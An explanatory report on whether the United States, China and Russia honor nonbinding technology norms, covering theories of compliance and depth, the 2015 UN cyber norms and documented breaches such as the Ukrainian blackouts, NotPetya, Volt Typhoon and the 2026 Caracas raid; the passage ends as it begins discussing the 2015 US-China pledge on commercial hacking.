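# Do great powers honor nonbinding technology norms they sign onto?

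## What counts as honoring a nonbinding technology norm?

A nonbinding norm is a rule of conduct that states accept in a shared text without creating a legal duty. Diplomats often call such rules "politically binding", and scholars group them with guidelines, declarations and pledges as soft law. Governments have used this form for several technologies whose misuse crosses borders, including computer networks, biological research, satellites and the internet. Most promises that governments and companies have made since 2023 about frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) also lack legal force. The record of the older norms is the closest available test of how such promises fare.

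The great powers here are the United States, China and Russia (the Soviet Union before 1992). They are a hard test for nonbinding norms because no court can easily enforce rules against them and few other states can risk punishing them. Whether they honor these norms depends a good deal on what "honor" means, because a state can do everything a text calls for even if the text did not change its behavior.

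### How a nonbinding text differs from a treaty

A treaty is a written agreement between states, governed by international law. It creates a duty to perform, responsibility for any violation, and remedies for the injured party, such as reparations or countermeasures (retaliation that would otherwise be unlawful). *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway, 2023) defines a nonbinding agreement as one without these features, so a government can ignore it without breaching an international duty or facing legal consequences. The government can also leave at any time, since the limits that international law places on leaving a treaty do not apply.

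Nonbinding agreements are also easier to enter. Under the US Constitution, a treaty needs the consent of two thirds of the senators present. The executive branch maintains that it can conclude nonbinding agreements on practically any topic without going to Congress.

Governments sometimes disagree about whether a text they agreed to is binding. The United States treated the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran as nonbinding, while Iran insisted it was binding. Wording is a poor guide. Bradley and colleagues found "shall" in 45 percent of the formal nonbinding agreements they collected, although State Department guidance warns against the word. The International Law Commission, the UN body of jurists that drafts and clarifies international law, is now working on the problem. Its drafting committee provisionally adopted five draft conclusions on nonbinding agreements, which the committee's chair, Fife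 (2026), presented in June 2026. According to ICLRC, a Russian center for international law, the Commission wants to help states tell binding and nonbinding agreements apart and does not plan to make nonbinding ones binding.

Governments choose the nonbinding form mostly because it is convenient. When members of Congress asked Secretary of State John Kerry why the Iran deal was not a treaty, he said that "you can't pass a treaty anymore". An official at the Environmental Protection Agency told Bradley and colleagues that the agency prefers nonbinding agreements because its funding might disappear. An antitrust official described them as a way to build trust with countries such as China, India and Russia before trying anything firmer. But nonbinding agreements are less credible, and great powers know it. When George W. Bush offered Vladimir Putin a nonbinding deal on weapons reductions, Putin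 held out for a legally binding one, partly to make sure the United States was committed.

Until recently nobody knew how many nonbinding agreements the United States had made, because no office kept a list. Bradley and colleagues sent freedom-of-information requests to 23 agencies and departments, sued three of the least responsive, and collected more than 3,000 agreements from about three decades. Over 800 are joint statements and communiqués, and over 2,400 are formal agreements from 34 agencies. By 2016, the last year they compared, the nonbinding agreements in the collection were beginning to outnumber the binding ones that the State Department had reported to Congress. Binding agreements had also become rarer, falling from an average of 257 executive agreements a year under Bill Clinton to 148 under Barack Obama.

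The true number of nonbinding agreements is surely higher. The Defense Department identified 6,000 documents that might fit the request and had handed over several hundred. The collection also leaves out standards issued by international organizations, which make up much of the soft law on technology. A December 2022 law for the first time requires the executive branch to report some nonbinding agreements to Congress, but it exempts those of the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies.

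A nonbinding agreement can be more precise and demanding than a treaty. Governments can also codify a nonbinding agreement by writing it into binding law, a step that matters for technology norms as it does in other fields. Regulators have based binding banking rules on the nonbinding Basel Accords, and Congress passed a statute to carry out the Kimberley Process, a nonbinding scheme to keep conflict diamonds off the market.

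### The norms, and what it means to sign one

In 2015 a UN group of governmental experts agreed on eleven voluntary norms for how states should behave in cyberspace, and the General Assembly endorsed them. One is that a state should not intentionally damage another country's critical infrastructure through a cyber operation.

The Biological Weapons Convention, a binding treaty in force since 1975, bans germ weapons but has no inspectors. In 1986 its members agreed to exchange yearly declarations, called confidence-building measures (CBMs), on matters such as high-containment laboratories and unusual disease outbreaks.

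The main space agencies adopted space debris guidelines in 2002 to limit the dead hardware in orbit, and the UN followed with its own version in 2007. The best known is the agencies' 25-year rule, which is that a spent satellite or rocket stage should leave low Earth orbit within 25 years of the end of its mission.

Governments have also made pledges at UN summits and in joint declarations about who manages the internet's shared resources and whether governments keep it open to their own people.

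A government can sign on to a nonbinding norm without a signature, by joining a consensus, voting for a resolution or issuing a joint statement. These acts differ in weight. A state that joins a consensus may simply have not objected, whereas a president who announces a pledge beside a foreign counterpart will find it harder to disown. Even a pledge announced this way can lack a published joint text. After Barack Obama and Xi Jinping reached an understanding on cybersecurity in 2015, the White House published a fact sheet and China published its own account of the visit, but neither released an agreed document.

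### Compliance, effect and depth

Compliance is conduct that matches what the text calls for, whatever the reason for it. Simmons (1998), in *Compliance with International Agreements*, distinguishes it from implementation, which means adopting domestic rules to carry out an agreement, and from effectiveness, which is whether the underlying problem improves. For example, members of the International Whaling Convention kept fully to their commission's quotas, but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high (Chayes and Chayes 1993, *On Compliance*).

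Effect is the difference the text made. It has to be estimated, because nobody can observe what the state would have done without the text. A text can have a large effect even where compliance is poor. The Soviet Union accepted the nonbinding Helsinki Final Act of 1975, which included human rights provisions, and went on jailing dissidents. But dissident groups across the Soviet bloc rallied around the text, and Bradley and colleagues note that many people consider it an important cause of the Soviet collapse.

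A pledge's depth is how much a state must change what it would otherwise do in order to keep the pledge. For example, a landlocked country's pledge to stop whaling has no depth because the country will comply fully without changing its behavior.

### Why good compliance may prove little

The idea of depth comes from Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996), a response to scholars they called the managerial school. These scholars had found that states mostly keep their agreements with little threat of punishment, and had concluded that future agreements do not need punishment.

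Downs and colleagues reply with a story about a school board member who doubts that orchestra rehearsals matter. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, which has cut rehearsals by 75 percent, and fifteen in a neighboring district that has cut none. She counts the mistakes, finds few in either district, and decides that rehearsals are a waste of money. She has overlooked the possibility that her district's orchestras switched to easier music.

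States seldom spend years negotiating a text they expect to break, so most existing agreements are ones the parties found easy to keep. A count of violations is therefore a poor guide to how the same states would treat a demanding agreement. Correcting for this requires a measure of difficulty. Downs and colleagues propose depth, which is how far an agreement requires a state to depart from what it would have done otherwise. They would estimate that baseline from the state's behavior at the time of signing or from the trend in the years before.

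Deeper agreements need heavier penalties when each side is tempted to cheat. Downs and colleagues show this with a model of two states that each charge tariffs of 100 percent and consider cutting them by the same amount. Both gain if both cut, but each does better for a while by cheating as the other complies. As the cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the agreement. Only the prospect that the other side will return to high tariffs deters cheating. In their calculation, a cut of 5 percent holds if cheating leads to two periods of lost cooperation. Longer penalties support deeper cuts, up to about 37 percent if the other side never cooperates again. The payoffs behind these numbers are illustrative, but the relationship holds for other subjects too.

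States that cannot or will not punish each other can therefore be expected to sign shallow agreements and keep them. The record will then show high compliance and little punishment. It would look the same if states were faithful by nature, so the compliance rate cannot show which explanation is right.

Downs and colleagues find that many agreements are shallow, requiring little that states would not have done anyway. The SALT interim agreement of 1972, the first strategic arms agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, froze land-based missile launchers at roughly the numbers the two sides already had or were building. SALT II allowed total nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent. Most of the cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals that people credit to the Montreal Protocol of 1987 came before states had ratified it.

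The arms treaties at the end of the Cold War are also awkward cases for Downs and colleagues, because they cut missiles and conventional forces steeply and had no provisions for enforcement. Downs and colleagues accept that deep agreements of this sort exist, but doubt that these were as deep as they look, since the Soviet system used as the baseline was disappearing. That may be right, but this kind of answer makes the theory hard to refute. They also admit that their argument loses most of its force if states mainly face coordination problems, such as choosing a common technical standard, in which nobody gains by defecting.

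### The managerial answer

Chayes and Chayes, two lawyers with long government service, assume that states tend to keep their agreements. They think nobody can measure whether this is true. It is unclear, for instance, how to weigh Iraq's unbroken respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They find the assumption plausible because officials have no time to reconsider the pros and cons of every commitment, bureaucracies follow rules out of routine, and negotiators fit the text to their governments' interests before anyone signs. They also argue that states feel obliged to obey the law, but this reason does not directly apply to nonbinding texts, so the case for assuming good faith is weaker there.

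On this view, most breaches are not deliberate, and Chayes and Chayes attribute many of them to unclear wording. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, for example, required early-warning radars to stand "along the periphery" of a country's territory. The Soviet Union built some as far as 400 kilometers inside its border, which was arguably allowed, and the United States tolerated them. It then built one at Krasnoyarsk, 700 kilometers from the nearest border, and eventually conceded that this was a violation. Unclear wording may explain the earlier radars, but the one at Krasnoyarsk was well beyond any reasonable reading of the treaty.

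Weak capacity is their other main explanation. Four years after the Montreal Protocol, only about half of its members had fully met the requirement to report their yearly consumption of the chemicals it controls, and most of the others were developing countries without the expertise to collect the data. Capacity matters most when a government has to change the behavior of private firms. Any state can refrain from testing a nuclear weapon in the atmosphere, but a state that promises to cut sulfur emissions has to write regulations, hire inspectors and make power companies comply. That takes years, so a state assessed soon after signing can appear to be breaking a promise it is trying to keep.

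Chayes and Chayes conclude that compliance with an agreement should be judged by whether departures stay within a level the other parties can accept, not by whether everyone complies strictly. On American interstate highways, for example, police tolerate an average speed of perhaps ten miles an hour above the limit, and the limit still works.

Downs and colleagues cite breaches that neither confusion nor poverty can explain. The naval treaty that the main sea powers signed in Washington in the 1920s limited converted aircraft carriers to 33,000 tons, but two American carriers were closer to 36,000. A Japanese cruiser exceeded its announced size by 20 percent.

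The managerial defense attributes violations to incapacity or vague wording, and its strength for great powers depends on the norm. Incapacity cannot excuse what a government's own hackers do, and any state that runs high-containment laboratories can fill in a yearly declaration. Incapacity is a better excuse when a norm covers private satellite operators or internet companies. Vague wording can excuse a great power as readily as a small one, and nonbinding texts are often vague.

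### A worked example

Suppose a state launches 50 satellites a year and signs a guideline under which it should remove every satellite at the end of its mission. When it signs, it removes 40 of every 50, or 80 percent. Two years later it removes 41, or 82 percent. Real records often look like this.

Compliance is now 82 percent, which sounds like a success. The effect depends on what the state would have done without the guideline:

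| Trend before signing | Rate expected after two years without the guideline | Actual rate | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady at 80% | 80% | 82% | 2 points |
| Rising by 1 point a year | 82% | 82% | none |
| Falling by 3 points a year | 74% | 82% | 8 points |

Assuming a steady trend, the guideline had a depth of 20 points, and the state covered two of them. Those two points amount to one satellite a year, which could be luck. If the guideline had called for a rate of only 80 percent, the state would have complied fully from the first day, and its record would provide no evidence of whether it would keep a burdensome promise.

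A second state's compliance rate might rise from 20 to 60 percent over the same two years. That is still lower than the first state's rate, but the guideline may have changed the second state's behavior far more.

### Four questions for every pledge

The example suggests that before calling any pledge kept or broken, one should first find out what its text calls for. If the wording is loose enough to cover almost any conduct, compliance is almost guaranteed and is little evidence of restraint.

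Judging whether a state honored a norm also requires comparing what it did before and after it signed. A single figure from after the signing, however high, cannot show a change, and the choice of starting year can decide the result. The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate agreement, used 1990 as the starting year for measuring emissions cuts.

It also matters who judges compliance. In the 1980s the Reagan administration wanted to develop missile defenses without breaking the 1972 treaty, so it set up a legal unit in the Defense Department to check each planned test against internal rules, and on that basis maintained that it had complied. The rules were secret and no Soviet lawyer had approved them, and Chayes and Chayes doubt that the administration would have accepted Soviet tests on the same terms. Verification, meaning agreed ways for others to check that a state is keeping its pledge,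 guards against such self-certification, but most nonbinding norms lack it. Judging compliance in cyberspace also requires attribution, which means someone has to establish, and be willing to announce, which state is behind an act.

Sanctions, cheaper technology or a recession can move a state toward a target it had no intention of meeting, so a change in its behavior may not be due to the norm. Russia's record under the Kyoto Protocol is a clear case. *How Compliance Understates Effectiveness* recounts that the 1990 baseline predated the collapse of the Soviet economy, so Russia's emissions had already fallen sharply through factory closures by the time it took on the commitment.

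## Have the great powers kept the UN norms for behavior in cyberspace?

Russia clearly broke the 2015 UN cyber norms three times between 2015 and 2017. China and the United States have mostly kept to the wording of the norms, which leaves out much of what their hackers do. The United States may have broken the norms in Caracas in January 2026.

### How the eleven norms came about

Russia opened the UN talks in 1998 by proposing a binding treaty on cybersecurity. According to *UN Norms*, a commentary from the British defense think tank RUSI, it wanted to hold back American development of a military technology in which Russia lagged far behind. The proposal failed to win consensus, so Russia suggested a group of governmental experts, a small UN body that meets behind closed doors and reports only what all its members accept. The first such group, in 2004, produced nothing because the United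 States objected. *Cyberspace and Geopolitics* (Ruhl, Hollis and colleagues, 2020) describes a workshop whose participants remembered the group members talking past one another until 2009, with Russia still pushing for arms control. In 2013 another group agreed that international law applies to cyberspace.

Experts from 20 states, including all three great powers, then met from July 2014 to June 2015 and wrote the eleven norms. The result was closer to what the United States wanted than to what Russia wanted. Grigsby (2015), in *The 2015 GGE Report*, relays Politico's view that the result was a breakthrough because it contained norms Washington had been promoting.

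The UN General Assembly endorsed the report without a vote on 23 December 2015, in its resolution *Developments in the field of information and telecommunications* (2015). The resolution called on every UN member to be guided by the norms (Kastelic, 2026, *Rules, norms and principles of responsible State behaviour*). The great powers therefore accepted the norms twice, first through their own experts and then by not objecting to the resolution. But Russia has never been content with them, and it told a later UN working group that voluntary norms benefit only the states with more advanced technology.

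The next expert group broke up in 2017, partly over how states may punish cyberattacks. Its members could not agree on how the law of war, self-defense and countermeasures apply, and Cuba and Russia especially opposed letting a state respond to a cyberattack by non-cyber means. The UN then ran two rival processes, one sponsored by the United States and the other by Russia. By 2021 both had reaffirmed the eleven norms.

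### Four testable norms

The experts lettered their norms from a to k in paragraph 13 of the report, so diplomats call them 13a, 13b and so on. Several are worded too weakly for any state to break. Under 13d, for instance, states "should consider how best to cooperate" against criminal and terrorist uses of the technology. Four are firmer, and Savage reproduces their wording in *2015 GGE Norms*.

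The most important norm is 13f, on critical infrastructure such as power grids, water supply and hospitals. Under it, a state should not carry out or knowingly support cyber activity that intentionally damages such infrastructure or otherwise impairs its service to the public. However, the norm applies only if the activity is also contrary to the state's "obligations under international law".

So 13f covers only acts that were already illegal, and it requires no change from a state that already obeyed the law. The experts applied the same limit to all eleven norms in paragraph 10 of their report, which the UN disarmament research institute reproduces on its Cyber Policy Portal. The norms are not meant to restrict anything that international law permits. Governments have not settled what the law permits in cyberspace, and only 37 had published a position on how it applies there by October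 2026, according to Khotcholava's *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices* (2026). The experts argue, also in paragraph 10, that such a norm gives other governments a standard for assessing a state's conduct and intentions. This is useful because a foreign ministry can accuse another state of breaking the norm without first taking a position on when a cyberattack amounts to a use of force.

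Under 13c, a state should not knowingly let others use its territory for "internationally wrongful acts". That is a legal term for a state's breach of its own obligations, so on a strict reading a ransomware attack by a criminal gang does not count unless a government is behind it. States also disagree about whether 13c restates a legal duty. Kastelic lists the Netherlands, the European Union and Iran among those who told the UN that it does, and Israel and Portugal among those who consider 13c voluntary.

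Under 13i, states should take "reasonable steps" to protect the supply chain of digital products. They should also try to prevent the spread of malicious tools and the use of "harmful hidden functions", such as a back door in a software update.

Norm 13k is the plainest of the four because it has no clause about international law and does not limit a state's duty to taking "reasonable steps". A state should not harm the information systems of another state's computer emergency response teams, the official units that help contain cyberattacks and repair the damage. It also should not use its own teams for malicious operations abroad. The rule resembles the protection of medics on a battlefield.

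### What the great powers kept out

RUSI says the UN talks on norms did not properly address crime, espionage or warfare, which it considers the major problems of cybersecurity. Crime went to a different UN office, where states have since agreed on a binding convention, also on a Russian proposal. Delegations routinely excluded espionage because it was politically too difficult.

Russia and China argued that naming the law of armed conflict in the report would legitimize fighting in what ought to be a "zone of peace". The experts therefore settled for listing that law's main principles (humanity, necessity, proportionality and distinction) in the report's section on international law, without saying where they came from. RUSI calls the idea of an exclusively peaceful cyberspace absurd, especially coming from Russia and China, but adds that some Western governments were not unhappy with the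 impasse because it left their own forces free to act.

The norms also do not cover malware that a state hides in another country's infrastructure for later use. A breach of 13f requires damage or impairment, and dormant malware causes neither. Every state with capable hackers gains from this gap. Sabotaging a power grid takes months of covert preparation, and the access it requires is equally useful for spying, so banning that preparation would also restrict espionage. RUSI judges that no major power is willing to renounce offensive cyber operations.

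In the terms that Downs and colleagues use, this was a shallow pledge, so breaches of it are more informative than good behavior.

### Russia: two blackouts and NotPetya

On 23 December 2015, the day the General Assembly endorsed the norms, hackers cut the power in parts of Ukraine. They took control of operators' computers at three regional electricity companies, opened circuit breakers remotely and left about 225,000 customers without power for up to six hours. They also wiped computers and jammed a call center so that customers could not report the outage. The matching dates are probably a coincidence. The hackers had been inside the companies' networks for months, since about the time the Russian expert was negotiating the norms in New York.

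Ukraine's security service blamed Russia within days. Almost five years later, in October 2020, the US Justice Department indicted six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, from a unit that researchers call Sandworm. The indictment also covered a second attack on the grid, which blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour in December 2016. Russia denied the accusations.

Both blackouts clearly breached 13f, because the hackers deliberately cut off an essential public service. Russia's only promising defense would be that it was at war with Ukraine, where fighting had gone on since 2014, and that the law of war applied instead. But Russia insisted at the time that it was not a party to that war, so it could not claim a party's rights. Even a party to a war must not aim at civilian targets, and the customers who lost power in 2015 lived far from the front.

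NotPetya did much more damage. In June 2017 hackers broke into a small Ukrainian company whose tax program many of the country's businesses used, and slipped malware into the program's updates. The malware looked like ransomware but permanently destroyed data. It hit Ukrainian banks, ministries and transport, then spread abroad through the networks of multinational firms, including the shipping company Maersk and the drug maker Merck. The White House estimated the total damage at $10 billion, a figure that Ruhl and colleagues repeat. The United States and Britain publicly blamed the Russian military in February 2018. The Kremlin rejected the accusation as groundless.

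The attack on Ukraine's infrastructure was a clear breach of 13f. The damage elsewhere is harder to classify, because 13f covers only intentional damage and the hackers may not have meant to stop container terminals in other countries. They were certainly reckless, but none of the experts' norms prohibits recklessness. Delivering the attack through a poisoned update also clearly breached 13i, because the update put a harmful hidden function in a product that its users had reason to trust.

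### Russia: the war and the ransomware gangs

Russia's cyberattacks since its full invasion of Ukraine are harder to judge. On 24 February 2022, about an hour before the ground assault, hackers broke into the management network of a satellite internet service owned by the American company Viasat and overwrote the memory of tens of thousands of modems. The Ukrainian military used the service, but so did civilians in several countries, and a German wind-turbine maker lost remote contact with 5,800 turbines. The European Union, Britain and the United States blamed Russia that May, and Russia denied responsibility.

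This attack is an arguable breach of norm 13f. A warring state may lawfully attack its enemy's military communications, and 13f does not cover lawful acts. But the invasion itself violated the UN Charter, and the attack also hit modems outside Ukraine whose users had no part in the war. Ruhl and colleagues describe the norms as rules for peacetime, which would mean they do not apply here, but governments have read them more broadly. The European Union said the attack went against the expectations of responsible behavior that all UN members, including Russia, had set. Kastelic found that several delegations, including Ukraine, the United States, China and Russia itself, cited cyber operations in armed conflicts as examples of states not following the norms.

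The same difficulty applies to the grid attacks that followed. RUSI's *Layered Ambiguity* (2026), an analysis of the later American raid on Caracas, notes that Sandworm timed a power cut in Ukraine to coincide with missile strikes in 2022, then used malware to wipe data. An attack on a civilian power supply is hard to justify under the law of war, so the case for a breach is stronger here than with Viasat. But the legal argument would be about the whole bombing campaign, and the hacking was a minor part of it.

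Russia's record under 13c concerns the ransomware gangs that have long worked from its territory. After one of them shut down the Colonial fuel pipeline on the American east coast in May 2021, Joe Biden said there was no evidence that the Russian government was involved, but that Russia had some responsibility to act. In January 2022 Russia's security service arrested members of another gang, REvil, at American request. The arrests showed that Russia could find such people when it wanted to. Cooperation largely ended when Russia invaded Ukraine a few weeks later.

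This is at most an arguable breach, because private crime does not count under the strict reading of "internationally wrongful acts". Some governments now allege more than tolerance. Romania told a UN meeting in July 2026 that it and its allies had just condemned hostile activity by groups that Russia controls, according to the automatic transcript in the UN's *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026). If Russia does control them, their attacks are Russia's own acts and norm 13f applies.

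### China: malware in reserve

In May 2023, Microsoft and the intelligence agencies of the United States and four allies disclosed a Chinese hacking group that Microsoft calls Volt Typhoon. The group had entered American communications, energy, transport and water systems, including some on Guam, which has large US military bases. In February 2024, the American agencies said the group had kept its access to some networks for at least five years. They said its choice of targets made little sense for espionage, and concluded that China was preparing to disrupt the systems in a crisis or war.

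China denied responsibility for the Volt Typhoon intrusions. Its national virus response center published several reports claiming that the US had invented Volt Typhoon and that a ransomware gang was behind the activity. In 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials had come close to admitting the intrusions at a private meeting in Geneva in December 2024, and that the Americans there understood them to be linking the hacking to US support for Taiwan. The remarks were indirect, and China has never repeated them in public.

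Norm 13f does not cover Volt Typhoon's intrusions because, as far as anyone has shown, the group damaged nothing and interrupted no service. One could argue that they violated American sovereignty, but states dispute whether sovereignty bars such intrusions, and the argument would also condemn most cyber espionage. To close this gap, RUSI proposes a new norm against placing malware in another state's infrastructure in peacetime for later disruption. It concedes that states could disagree about what counts as peacetime and that no state will renounce surprise attack.

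The closest case to a Chinese breach of 13f is a blackout in Mumbai in October 2020, but the evidence does not support calling it one. The American security firm Recorded Future later reported that a China-linked group had got into Indian power companies, and a state minister suggested sabotage. India's power minister blamed the outage on human error.

On the public record, China has complied with 13f, but nothing suggests that the norm is the reason. No established case shows China sabotaging another country's infrastructure before 2015 either, so its behavior did not change, and Volt Typhoon looks like an effort to keep such sabotage possible. A war over Taiwan would test Chinese restraint better than the past decade has.

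### The United States and the Caracas blackout

The norms also mostly fail to cover American conduct before Caracas. The New York Times reported in June 2019 that the United States had stepped up its placement of malware in Russia's power grid, which Donald Trump denied. If the report is true, this was the same kind of act as Volt Typhoon, and the norms did not cover it either. After Iran shot down an American drone that month, Trump called off an airstrike and then reportedly had Cyber Command, the US military's hacking force, attack Iranian intelligence. 13f did not cover that attack because the reported target was not a public service.

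On 3 January 2026 American forces flew into Caracas and captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Parts of the city lost power during the raid. Trump said afterward that the lights were off "due to a certain expertise that we have". General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, spoke of Cyber Command and Space Command "layering different effects". Cyber Command said only that it was proud to support the operation, according to Axios' *Maduro raid had telltale signs of a cyber-enabled blackout*.

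According to SecurityWeek's *New Reports Reinforce Cyberattack's Role in Maduro Capture Blackout*, unnamed officials went further, telling The New York Times that American hackers had turned off the power, restored it within minutes and interfered with air defense radar. But some neighborhoods near the base where the Americans found Maduro had no power for up to 36 hours.

The grid was also physically damaged. For CyberScoop's *The Caracas operation suggests cyber was part of the plan* (2026), reporters gathered photographs and videos from at least three substations, showing large bullet holes, wrecked equipment, leaking oil and, in one case, fires still burning. Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm, confirmed the locations, and Venezuela's government blamed missiles. Power-grid specialists who saw the footage thought this damage could have caused the outages by itself. One questioned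 why attackers who planned to shoot at the substations would also need hackers. Neither the Pentagon nor Cyber Command had publicly confirmed a cyberattack on the grid when the article was published.

The experts drew opposite conclusions from the fact that power returned to several places within about two hours. A former Air Force cyber officer told Axios that this was too quick for a bombed substation. CyberScoop's experts thought it fitted physical damage, since hackers could have switched the power back on in minutes. Both kinds of attack may have happened, with hackers first dimming the grid briefly and gunfire then keeping it down. RUSI adds jamming aircraft and graphite bombs, which short-circuit power lines, to the possible causes. It also notes that Venezuela's neglected grid had been failing for years, which makes sabotage easy and hard to recognize.

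Norm 13f covers only digital operations, so it applies to the blackout only if one caused it. If American helicopters shot out the substations, the United States may have violated the UN Charter, but it did not violate 13f. If hackers cut the power, even for a few minutes, they impaired a public service on purpose, and the remaining question is whether that was unlawful. Washington presented the raid as the arrest of an indicted criminal, which is a weak justification for sending 150 aircraft to seize another country's president without the consent of its government or the Security Council. The blackout is therefore an arguable breach, because the legal case against the United States is strong but the facts are uncertain and may stay so. An industrial security specialist told Axios that determining the cause would require data that the Venezuelan power company might not have. The same question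 of legality arises under the law of war for any American cyber operation in the 2026 conflict with Iran, where a strike on military networks would fall outside 13f but one on a civilian utility might not.

Venezuela had accused the United States of cyberattacks before. Maduro blamed one for a 2019 blackout that covered most of the country, but most experts traced the blackout to a fire on the lines from the country's main dam. In December 2025, a week after the US military seized one of its tankers, the state oil company blamed Washington for an attack that took down its website and reportedly held up cargoes. Independent researchers have not confirmed that claim, though it is harder to dismiss after the events in Caracas.

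### Rigged products and emergency teams

All three powers have questionable records on norm 13i. Besides NotPetya, the US government has accused Russia of the 2020 SolarWinds attack, in which it says Russia's foreign intelligence service hid a back door in the American company's software updates. About 18,000 customers installed them. Russia denied that accusation too. Also in 2020, American prosecutors charged five Chinese hackers with planting malicious code in software companies' products, though it is less clear how far the Chinese state directed them.

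The American case is older and better documented. The Washington Post and two European broadcasters revealed in 2020 that the CIA had secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss firm that sold rigged encryption machines to more than 120 governments over decades. The CIA kept the firm until 2018, three years after the United States agreed to norm 13i.

These three cases are arguable breaches. The norm asks states to seek to prevent hidden functions, and secretly rigging a product does the opposite. But a government can reply that it only used the access to spy, that the norm concerns "harmful" functions, and that the experts never meant to ban espionage.

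No great power has a comparably documented breach of 13k. In early 2024 hackers broke into systems at CISA, the American agency that includes the national emergency response team. CISA took two of the systems offline and did not say who was responsible for the hack. The lack of a comparably documented breach may be due partly to the norm's plain wording and partly to how little a state gains by attacking such teams, which mostly give advice and repair systems.

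### Accusations against American agencies

China now publishes accusations with named suspects, as the United States does. In 2022 its virus response center accused the US National Security Agency of hacking a university in Xi'an that does aerospace and military research. In April 2025 police in Harbin named three people as NSA agents and accused them of attacking the Asian Winter Games and infrastructure in the surrounding province. That October the Ministry of State Security said the NSA had broken into the center that keeps China's official time, which communications, finance and power systems rely on.

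Russia's security service claimed in 2023 that the NSA had infected thousands of iPhones in Russia, including diplomats', with Apple's help. Apple denied helping. The Russian security firm Kaspersky confirmed that such an infection had hit its own staff but did not say who was behind it.

Most of this, if true, is espionage, which the norms do not cover. The Harbin and time-center allegations would fall under 13f if China showed damage or disruption, but it has not. Apple's alleged help would fall under 13i. The published evidence comes mostly from Chinese and Russian state bodies, and outsiders cannot check much of it. Western accusations often rest on undisclosed intelligence too, but the indictment of the Sandworm officers was far more detailed than most, and private security firms had independently examined the malware.

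The UN has not settled how states should make such accusations. Kastelic reports that the United States, Germany and France have called attribution a sovereign national decision or defended their own methods, while China, Cuba and Pakistan want an impartial international body to handle it. Russia told the working group that claims must rest on "undisputable technical facts", a standard that almost no cyber accusation could meet. The 2021 expert group, which included all three great powers, had concluded only that states should substantiate accusations.

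### Why there is no compliance rate

No one can say how often states keep these norms. Ruhl and colleagues drew on a 2019 workshop where about three dozen officials, company security chiefs and academics concluded that states are too secretive about their conduct for anyone to measure adherence. The known cases are a biased sample because quiet tampering, unlike a blackout, may never come to light. Any count of violations therefore favors the states that are better at hiding them.

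The existing tools are forms of self-assessment. One is the National Survey of Implementation, a voluntary questionnaire that helps a government identify what prevents it from carrying out the norms. It had wide support from other regions, but Russia and Iran opposed such tools, and the working group's final report in 2025 does not mention the survey. Russia nonetheless submitted a review of how well its own legislation complies with the norms. Such a review does not establish whether a government follows the norms in practice, since one with suitable laws can still order its military hackers to turn off a neighbor's electricity.

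The other tool is a checklist of practical actions that the chair of the working group drafted in 2024. The United States, Russia and Egypt expressed reservations about it, and Cuba and Iran opposed it. RUSI finds that it sets a low baseline, with steps such as acknowledging receipt of a message. Governments adopted the group's final report by consensus on 11 July 2025 and left the checklist for a successor body to finish. In *Rare UN Consensus and Progress on Cybersecurity*, Bean welcomed the consensus as a breakthrough but found that negotiators had weakened the language on carrying out the norms.

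No outside body inspects whether states keep the norms. RUSI says creating a cyber counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, would be technically difficult and politically unacceptable.

### The Global Mechanism

The successor body is the UN Global Mechanism, a permanent forum for all member states that began work in 2026. Its organizational session in March ended without an agreed agenda after Russia and Iran asked for changes, according to Digital Watch's *3rd meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism*. Delegations adopted an agenda on 20 July, at the opening of the first full session.

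That session repeated the old argument over whether the rules should be binding. NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), an account from a Russian information-security association, reports that the Russian delegation pressed for legally binding agreements. China submitted a paper promoting "digital sovereignty", its name for a state's authority over its own digital affairs, which its foreign ministry publicized in *China Releases Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance* (2026). In the earlier working group, the United States had argued that the problem is states' failure to comply with the norms they already have. Both sides have a point. Russia is right that voluntary norms have not restrained the strongest states much, but its own attacks are the best evidence of that, and a binding treaty without verification would leave violations just as hard to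 prove.

Delegations also spent time on procedure. The chair, El Salvador's ambassador Egriselda López, chose four countries to lead two thematic groups, one on threats to critical infrastructure and one on helping states build up their defenses. According to the United Nations transcript, China objected that nobody had ever appointed such facilitators without consensus, and that letting the chair pick the popular topics would turn consensus into a kind of voting. States also blocked 50 of the 92 outside organizations that applied to take part. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* (2026) explains that any state could block an applicant without giving a reason. Many of those shut out were network operators and researchers, who are among the people best placed to document a breach.

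EU Cyber Direct, a research and diplomacy project, expects modest results at first, such as a working directory of emergency contacts and a shared understanding of how the norms apply to ransomware. It sees some hope that the yearly sessions and a review conference every fifth year could become occasions when governments have to show what they have done. The thematic groups are due to first meet on 7–11 December 2026. They can make recommendations, but the Mechanism decides everything by consensus, so a state accused of breaking a norm can veto any finding against it.

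## Did the 2015 pledge between the United States and China stop commercial hacking?

Diplomats left espionage out of the UN norms because it was too contentious. But in September 2015, three months after the UN experts finished the norms, the United States and China promised not to hack foreign companies to benefit their own. Chinese break-ins at American companies fell steeply around that time, but the decline began more than a year before the pledge. By the end of 2018, American officials were publicly accusing China of breaking it.

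### The wording

In 2015, the United States and China pledged that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property," including trade secrets and confidential business data, with the aim of giving companies or industries a competitive edge. The pledge appears in both the White House fact sheet *President Xi Jinping's State Visit to the United States* (2015) and the Chinese foreign ministry's *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015). The summit produced no joint document on cybersecurity, but the two sides had negotiated common language beforehand, according to Pacific Forum (2016), a research institute.

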